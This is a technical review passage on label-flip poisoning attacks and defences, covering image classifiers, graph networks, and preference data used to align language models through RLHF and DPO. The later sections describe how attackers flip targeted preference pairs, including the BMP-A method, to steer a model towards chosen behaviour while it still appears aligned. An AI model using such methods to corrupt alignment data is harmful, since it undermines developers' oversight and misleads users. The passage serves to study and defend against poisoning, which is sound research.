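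On CIFAR-100, the results were less one-sided. With 40% of the labels flipped, plain cross-entropy scored 35.4%, Peer Loss 37.1% and T-Revision 40.6%. T-Revision led plain cross-entropy by 5 points, compared with 9 under symmetric noise. At 60%, T-Revision scored 13.1%, below plain cross-entropy at 17.7% and Peer Loss at 19.5%. RoG did best at all three budgets, with 70.6%, 58.6% and 25.7%. Instance-dependent noise did much less damage here. At 40%, plain cross-entropy, T-Revision and Peer Loss all scored between 62% and 64%.

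The attacker doesn't need to know the network's architecture. A 40-layer DenseNet trained with plain cross-entropy scored 57.5% on CIFAR-10 with 40% BadLabel flips, about the same as PreAct-ResNet18. Choosing the flips mattered less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With 40% of the MNIST labels wrong, plain cross-entropy scored 74.4% under BadLabel, 77.1% under instance-dependent noise, and 97.5% under symmetric noise.

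### Wrong labels that networks learn first

Many of these methods rely on a pattern called early learning. When flips are random, a network fits the correct labels before the wrong ones, so a low loss early in training is a sign that a label is correct. BadLabel reverses this order. Zhang and colleagues used it to flip 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that after five epochs the flipped labels tended to have lower losses than the correct ones. In a DivideMix run, the two groups were hard to tell apart by epoch ten.

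The location of the flips probably explains the reversal. A cluster of typical, similar images that all have the same wrong label is easy to learn. The remaining correct labels are more often on ambiguous images, which take longer to learn.

In that case, a method that keeps low-loss examples keeps the flipped labels and discards correct ones. This fits the results at 60%, where Co-teaching scored 14.4% and DivideMix 28.4%, compared with 39.6% for plain cross-entropy. But the reversal doesn't explain every result, because early-learning regularization also relies on early predictions and still beat plain cross-entropy by 9 points at 20% and 4 points at 40%.

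Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether generalized cross-entropy (GCE) has the same problem, but it probably would, because it gives less weight to labels to which the network assigns low probability. Suppose that early in training the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the flipped labels and 0.4 to the unflipped ones. At q = 0.7, GCE keeps 93% of the cross-entropy gradient for the flipped labels but only 53% for the unflipped ones.

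### Robust DivideMix

Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence, Robust DivideMix, which uses the reversed learning order to find the flipped labels. Like DivideMix, it trains two networks, splits the data into examples with trusted labels and examples whose labels it ignores, and trains on both parts with a semi-supervised method.

The new step comes after a short warm-up of four epochs on CIFAR-10. It represents each label as a list with a 1 for the recorded class and a 0 for every other class. To each entry it adds λ times the loss of that class, where λ is a step size, and then calculates the loss on the changed label. If the class with the largest entry becomes the new label, a label changes when its probability is more than

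exp(1/λ)

times the probability of the least likely class. At λ = 0.8, this factor is 3.5.

Suppose the network gives one image's recorded label a probability of 0.9 and the least likely class 0.001. The step changes the label to the least likely class, which raises its loss from 0.1 to 6.9. For another image, the network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.2 and the least likely class 0.06, and the label stays the same, with a loss of 1.6. The step therefore gives the highest losses to labels that the network has already fitted, which under BadLabel are mostly the flipped ones.

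A statistical model then divides the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and the defence treats the labels in the low-loss group as correct. In later epochs, the defence makes new splits from the ordinary losses, but accepts a split only if the statistical model converges quickly, which indicates that the two groups are distinct.

On CIFAR-10, Robust DivideMix reached an accuracy of 92.1% at a budget of 20%, 86.7% at 40%, 76.5% at 60% and 27.4% at 80%. DivideMix reached 84.8%, 58.4%, 28.4% and 6.9% at the same budgets. At a budget of 40%, Robust DivideMix's accuracy fell to 60.2% without the label change and to 53.5% without the check on later splits.

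Robust DivideMix had weaker results elsewhere. ProMix did better on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise. On CIFAR-100, Robust DivideMix scored 65.3% at 20% noise, slightly below DivideMix, and 46.6% at 40%, 12 points below RoG. It was clearly ahead only at 60% and 80%. With 40% class-conditional noise on CIFAR-10, it scored 86.9%, compared with 94.2% for DivideMix and 85.2% for plain cross-entropy.

The defence also depends on knowing what kind of wrong labels to expect. Zhang and colleagues used λ = 0.2 for random noise on CIFAR-10, and 0.5 to 1.0 for BadLabel, depending on the budget. With λ = 0.2, accuracy under 40% BadLabel flips drops from 86.7% to 70.3%. With λ = 0.8, average accuracy under random noise drops by 12 points for symmetric, 19 for instance-dependent and 27 for class-conditional noise. When the network learns the correct labels first, a large step raises their losses.

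A defender can't tell from the flip rate alone which value of λ to use. An attacker could make the choice harder by combining BadLabel with scattered flips, so that no single λ suits all the flips.

### Human errors lie between random and chosen flips

The human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 contain unintentional but uneven errors, which can be compared with random flips and chosen flips at almost the same noise rate. DivideMix scored 95.1% with 40% symmetric noise, 92.6% with the noisiest human labels, of which 40.2% are wrong, and 58.4% with 40% BadLabel flips. Robust DivideMix scored 94.8%, 92.7% and 86.7% in the same three cases.

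Human labelling errors reduce accuracy more for robust losses than for DivideMix. The table shows Lemire Paquin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer network, as percentages averaged over three runs. The active negative loss resembles the active-passive loss but replaces mean absolute error (MAE) with another term.

| Loss | 40% symmetric noise | Human labels, 40.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
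| Active-passive loss | 86.0 | 79.7 |
| Normalized cross-entropy with asymmetric GCE | 86.2 | 79.9 |
| Active negative loss | 87.3 | 80.2 |
| Multi-class unhinged loss | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| Symmetrized GCE | 87.6 | 78.5 |
| α-MAE | 88.2 | 81.3 |

All six losses scored 6 to 9 points lower with human labels. Five of them are exactly symmetric, so symmetry alone doesn't prevent this drop. The losses still work reasonably well on milder human noise. On three label sets that use one worker's answer per image, α-MAE scored 89.4% to 89.6%, about 3 points lower than with clean labels.

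BadLabel did much more damage. Compared with 40% symmetric noise, it lowered accuracy by 21 points for plain cross-entropy, 30 for T-Revision and 31 for Peer Loss. These tests used a different network, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but the difference in damage is too large for the network to be the main reason.

### Losses and budgets that nobody tested

BadLabel is strong evidence that good results with random flips don't carry over to flips chosen by an attacker. It is weaker evidence about the losses with robustness proofs, because MAE, GCE, symmetric cross-entropy and forward correction are not among the eleven methods tested. T-Revision uses a transition matrix, but it also learns a change to that matrix during training, so its failure could come from the estimate of the matrix rather than from the correction.

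The budgets are also large. Even the smallest, 20%, means 10,000 wrong labels out of 50,000, while an attacker who controls a few annotators might manage only 1% or 5%. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues computed the flips against ordinary training rather than any defence, so ProMix's 95.0% at a budget of 20% doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who ran ProMix while choosing the flips. The best-epoch figures are optimistic too. At a budget of 60%, DivideMix scored 28.4% at its best epoch but 16.2% over the last ten.

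There appear to be few published tests of MAE, GCE, symmetric cross-entropy or forward correction against label flips chosen to harm a deep network. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025) give label-changing attackers as one motive for the newer losses in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, but the experiments they list use symmetric, class-conditional, human and other real-world noise.

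ANTIDOTE lets the learner reweight the training examples to lower the loss, within a limit on how far the weights may depart from equal, so the learner can in effect drop some examples that don't fit. The main theorem assumes that the flip rate r is the same at every input, that the true label is more frequent than any other, and that one of the classifiers the learner can choose is right everywhere. Under these assumptions, if the limit is just large enough to drop a share r of the data, only the true classifier has the lowest loss.

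Chosen flips break the first assumption. In the two-class example, the attacker flips 5,500 of the 10,000 labels in one region. A limit that matches the overall flip rate of 11% allows the learner to drop 5,500 examples. The true classifier has zero loss if the learner drops the flipped examples, but so does a classifier that is wrong throughout the region if the learner drops the 4,500 correctly labelled ones. The method can't distinguish them, and a limit of 5,000 examples would favour the wrong classifier.

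### Chosen flips in graph networks

Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) tested several defences against attacks that choose 5% to 30% of the training labels to flip, in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*. The attacks use simpler models as stand-ins for the graph network. One, NTK, uses a kernel, and another, SMulti, handles more than two classes.

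Three of the defences, PIGNN, RTGNN and CRGNN, were built for random noise. Bissessur and colleagues propose CoLAT, which extends training against simulated flips. It looks for nodes whose labels don't fit their neighbours' labels and flips these nodes' labels during training. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test labels with 20% of the training labels flipped.

| Data and attack | No defence | PIGNN | RTGNN | CRGNN | CoLAT |
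|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML, NTK | 53.8 | 51.6 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 66.9 |
| Cora ML, SMulti | 49.3 | 69.1 | 51.5 | 49.3 | 74.7 |
| Citeseer, NTK | 36.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 | 37.1 | 66.7 |
| Citeseer, SMulti | 61.7 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 43.9 | 62.0 |
| PubMed, NTK | 48.2 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 55.3 | 74.5 |
| PubMed, SMulti | 60.2 | 69.0 | 53.9 | 62.1 | 74.9 |

The defences against random noise gave mixed results. Compared with no defence, PIGNN raised accuracy by 8 to 20 points under SMulti, but under NTK its effect ranged from a 2-point drop to a 1-point gain. The table includes none of the robust losses or matrix corrections that have a noise-tolerance proof.

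The experiment also shows that flipping a few labels can greatly reduce accuracy when labels are scarce and errors spread through links. Without a defence, accuracy on Cora ML fell from 82.7% to 64.7% when the NTK attack flipped 10% of the training labels, or just 28 labels.

CoLAT relies on the fact that linked nodes often belong to the same class, and ordinary image datasets have no such links. In one run on Cora ML, it restored 10 of the 28 flipped labels. On Actor, where links are weak evidence of class, accuracy under NTK was no better with CoLAT than without a defence.

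### Flips chosen at every training step

In BadLabel, the attacker chooses the flips before training starts. In distributed training, where many computers contribute data or gradients, an attacker may be able to change labels during training. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the current model and gradients at every step and uses them to choose new flips.

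The attacker controls a share k of the examples in each batch and can flip a share b of their labels, so the budget per step is kb. The aim is to turn the training gradient away from the honest one, which the true labels would produce. For logistic regression with several classes, the honest gradient has one row Δ_c for each class c. Changing the label of an input x from y to c moves the gradient against the honest direction in proportion to

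(Δ_c − Δ_y)·x.

The attacker calculates this value for every controlled example and every wrong class, then flips the labels with the largest positive values. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other flips within the budget would turn the average gradient further from the honest one at that step. The proof doesn't cover the damage over a whole training run.

The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with logistic regression and a two-layer network, both trained with cross-entropy. The attack generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random label flips. It also worked when the server combined gradients from different computers with a median or a trimmed mean, which are meant to limit the influence of extreme contributions. Each poisoned gradient may not look extreme, since it comes from real inputs with possible labels.

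The test also separates the effect of choosing examples from the effect of the number of flips. An attacker who controls a random 10% of the examples and flips all their labels makes as many flips as one who controls every example and flips 10%, but only the second can choose which examples get wrong labels. In tests on handwritten 0s and 1s, wider access often did more damage than a higher flip rate within a small group, even with the same total number of flips.

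This attacker is stronger than BadLabel's in one respect. Its budget applies to each step, so over a whole run it can change the labels of many more examples than the budget suggests.

A bounded loss might weaken this attack. With two classes and cross-entropy, a flip changes the gradient with respect to an example's score by 1, whatever the network predicts. With MAE, the change is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. That is 0.5 for an undecided network but only 0.02 at p = 0.99. An attacker who knew the loss would therefore target examples the network is unsure about, and would do best early in training, when there are many of them. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's main experiments use only cross-entropy, so they don't show how much of this protection would remain.

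## Preference labels for language models

To train a language model on human preferences, developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Each recorded choice is a binary label, which an attacker can flip by swapping the winner and loser without changing any text. Many of these attackers have a narrower aim than those in the earlier sections. They want to steer the model towards particular behaviour rather than lower its overall accuracy.

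### From preferences to a loss

A reward model is a network that gives each answer a score r. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Developers train the reward model by minimizing cross-entropy on the recorded preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without moving too far from a starting model, called the reference policy. A policy here is a language model treated as a set of probabilities for possible answers.

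Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The reward of an answer is β times the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference policy. The setting β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. If the margin m is the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, the DPO loss is

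log(1 + exp(−m)).

This is two-class cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, and a flip changes the sign of m.

Honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better. If 70% of them prefer A, then 30% of the honest labels favor B, and no reward model can fit them all. Theorems that require a clean risk of zero therefore don't apply. Disagreement also reduces the number of labels an attacker needs to flip. With a 70/30 split, flipping just over 20% of the labels from A to B gives B the majority, compared with just over 50% if annotators always agreed. But the closer the two answers are in quality, the less the attacker gains by reversing the preference.

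### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply backward correction to the DPO loss. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), assumes that chance flips every preference independently with the same known probability ε, which is below one half. The loss is

((1 − ε) × (DPO loss on the recorded order) − ε × (DPO loss on the reversed order)) / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, the two weights are 1.33 and 0.33. The average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the true order.

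The DPO loss on the reversed order is always m higher than on the recorded order, so the rDPO loss simplifies to

log(1 + exp(−m)) − (ε/(1 − 2ε)) m.

The second term is a multiple of the unhinged loss, apart from a constant, so it adds the same amount to the pull of every label, whatever the model predicts. Under DPO, a label's pull is the probability the model gives to the reversed order. Under rDPO, it is higher by 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and by 0.75 at ε = 0.3. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped pair therefore pushes rDPO harder in the wrong direction than it pushes DPO, but they argue that training still moves the right way on average because fewer than half of the preferences are flipped.

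Their main theorem is simplest for log-linear policies, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalizing term. With n pairs and d features, the error in the learned weights is at most of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n).

By this bound, rDPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, the same factor as for the 0–1 loss. The factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20%. The result also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the training pairs cover all the features well. For neural networks, the bound contains a further term that doesn't vanish as the number of pairs grows.

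Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to complete film reviews with a positive sentiment, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. After 1,000 steps, rDPO had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels, while DPO with the flipped labels had 0.88. The same correction in a reward model raised RLHF's mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94. They also tested human preferences with an unknown error rate, and ε = 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2 7B, rDPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51%, and DPO by 46%.

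### Symmetric losses for preferences

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SymPO, which replaces the logistic function in DPO with a symmetric loss, such as the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(m)) or the ramp loss. The paper's noise model has one flip rate for pairs in which the first answer is better and another for pairs in which the second is better, both below one half.

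Nishimori and colleagues argue that noise that flips the two labels at different rates is equivalent to symmetric noise at the average rate, because swapping the positions of two answers reverses the label. If the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and noise flips none of those labels but half of the others, the equivalent rate is 10%. By the symmetric-loss proof, such flips don't change the ranking of reward functions. They also prove that the best reward function puts all answers in the right order, and that this order is enough for the trained policy to earn more true reward than the reference policy. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and flips that don't depend on the individual pair. It doesn't cover the size of the rewards.

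The motivating example for the two flip rates is an annotator who always prefers answers from GPT-4 to those from an older model. But this annotator violates the theorem's conditions, because all the errors fall on pairs in which the older model gave the better answer, and the flip rate on those pairs is 100%. A reward model that can tell the two models' styles apart would learn the annotator's bias with either a symmetric loss or cross-entropy.

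The main experiments used Llama-3.2 3B, random label flips, and 20,000 training pairs each from the Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback datasets. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged more helpful than a reference answer.

| Method | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
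| rDPO with the true ε | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| SymPO, ramp loss | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| SymPO, sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

Here rDPO did no better than DPO, even though it used the true flip rate, possibly because random flips shrink the learned margins without changing which answer has the higher reward, and a win rate may depend little on their size. The sigmoid loss did best. On UltraFeedback it led DPO by 5.2 points at 40% added flips, but it also led by 3.0 points without them, so the added noise accounts for only about 2 points of the lead. The losses differed more in a test where reward models learned which of two handwritten digits was larger. With 40% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss scored 68.8%, the ramp loss 70.8% and cross-entropy 58.3%.

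### Attacks that choose which preferences to flip

An attack in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) finds the preference pairs about a particular topic and swaps the winner and loser in all or some of them. The reward model then gives wrong scores on that topic. Because the flips are concentrated, the attack can succeed with few of them. If 2% of all pairs concern the topic and 70% of the honest labels there favor the better answer, flipping just over 0.4% of all labels would give the worse answers the majority. The correction in rDPO wouldn't help a flexible model, because it uses a single flip rate, which leaves the cut-off between the two answers at 50%.

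*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats the choice of which labels to flip as an optimization problem. It analyses the lowest cost of moving a reward model to the attacker's target, and uses convex or linear programming to reduce the cost of existing attacks. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), a 2024 study by Wang and others showed that preference flips can make a model biased or verbose while it still appears well aligned on typical prompts.

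For DPO, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that an attacker can work out the effect of each flip before training. With a log-linear policy, flipping a pair changes the sum of the gradients by

β × (features of the true winner − features of the true loser).

The shift in the gradient from flipping a label is the same at every stage of training. An attacker who wants training to end at a particular policy can therefore calculate the gradient at that policy using the true labels, then look for flips whose shifts cancel it. The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A) picks these flips one at a time, each time taking the pair whose shift is most strongly correlated with the part of the gradient not yet cancelled. The attacker doesn't have to retrain the model for every candidate set of flips.

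### Noise-robust objectives under attack

In March 2025, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* listed label flips and attacks on robust versions of preference training as questions for future work. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested rDPO against both random flips and flips chosen by an attacker. They used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit, and flipped the labels on 30% of them. A small language model turned each answer into 384 fixed features, and the policy was log-linear in those features.

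Both attacks targeted ordinary DPO. One flipped the pairs with the largest shifts, and the other was BMP-A. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each trained policy and the policy that DPO learns from clean labels, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means the two policies are identical.

| Method | No flips | Random | Largest shifts | BMP-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
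| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The BMP-A attack did seven times as much damage to DPO as the same number of random flips. rDPO had a quarter of DPO's divergence when the flips were random, but two to almost four times DPO's divergence when the attacker chose them, even though rDPO was given the true flip rate in every case.

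A simplified example shows how the correction can backfire. Suppose the better answer exceeds the worse one by 1 on some feature in 30% of the pairs and by 0.3 in the rest, for an average difference of 0.51. Flipping a random 30% of the labels reduces the recorded average to 0.20. At the start of training, every label has a gradient weight of 0.5 under DPO and 1.25 under rDPO with ε = 0.3, and this 2.5-fold increase exactly offsets the reduction.

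If the attacker instead flips the 30% of pairs with the large differences, the recorded average becomes −0.09. DPO then starts to learn that people dislike the feature, and rDPO learns the same thing 2.5 times as fast. rDPO also ends further from the truth, because its extra term still pushes in the wrong direction at the point where DPO would stop.

The BMP-A results fit this account. The attacker's target policy was 40.3 from the clean policy in parameter distance. DPO ended 30.7 from the clean policy, while rDPO ended at least 54 from it, further than the target.

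The experiment may also be indirect evidence about SymPO, which minimizes a symmetric loss, the sigmoid loss. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. With the setting that Yang and colleagues used, its objective is the negative logarithm of the average of 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Minimizing this over the whole dataset is equivalent to minimizing the average sigmoid loss, so Dr. DPO's poor results under attack would suggest that SymPO would also do poorly. However, Dr. DPO ended almost exactly at the DPO policy on clean labels, which is hard to explain if it had reached the minimum of the sigmoid loss. The divergence also penalizes wrong margins even when the answers are in the right order, and SymPO's guarantee covers only the order. A direct test of SymPO would be more informative.

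The attacks hardly changed the policies trained with WDPO and KLDPO, which were designed to handle differences between the training population and later users. But even without any flipped labels, these policies were about 0.09 away from the clean policy. The penalty in the table, which keeps the model's parameters near those of the reference policy, has a similar drawback.

### Removing the most influential pairs

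Yang and colleagues' own defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs whose flips would shift the gradient most, without trying to find out which pairs the attacker flipped. The defender needs an upper limit K on the number of flips. For any set of up to K flips among N pairs, the flips that survive can change the average gradient by at most

Kδ/(N − K),

where δ is the largest shift among the remaining pairs. Like the bound for bounded losses, this holds however the attacker chooses the flips. The full guarantee adds the bias from discarding clean pairs, and it applies to log-linear policies whose parameters stay within a limited region during training.

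In the attack on the largest shifts, Trim-K removed every flipped pair and left a divergence from the clean policy of only 0.018. Under BMP-A, it removed just 42% of the flipped pairs along with many clean ones, and did slightly worse than DPO. Adding the penalty reduced the divergence to 0.118, but WDPO and KLDPO were still slightly closer to the clean policy.

These results come from log-linear policies, not a fully fine-tuned language model, and the divergence doesn't measure the quality of the answers. In a neural network, the shift from a flip changes during training, so an attacker can't calculate it only once. BMP-A still worked on a small nonlinear network with 6,000 training pairs. At a budget of 30%, DPO's divergence was 0.213, and Trim-K with the penalty reduced it to 0.115.

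Yang and colleagues point out that a budget of 30% is also a severe test. They ran BMP-A with smaller budgets on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, measuring the divergence over two answers per prompt. At 5%, DPO's divergence was 0.010–0.015 without the penalty and 0.023–0.039 with it, so the defence did more harm than the attack. At 30%, the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.071–0.120 to 0.032–0.072.

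The tests with smaller budgets didn't include rDPO. With ε = 0.05, each label's gradient at the start of training is only 11% larger than in DPO, so rDPO should neither help nor hurt much. But defenders may set ε higher to allow for ordinary annotator mistakes. At ε = 0.2, the initial gradient is 67% larger for every label, including those the attacker flipped, even if they make up only 5% of the total.
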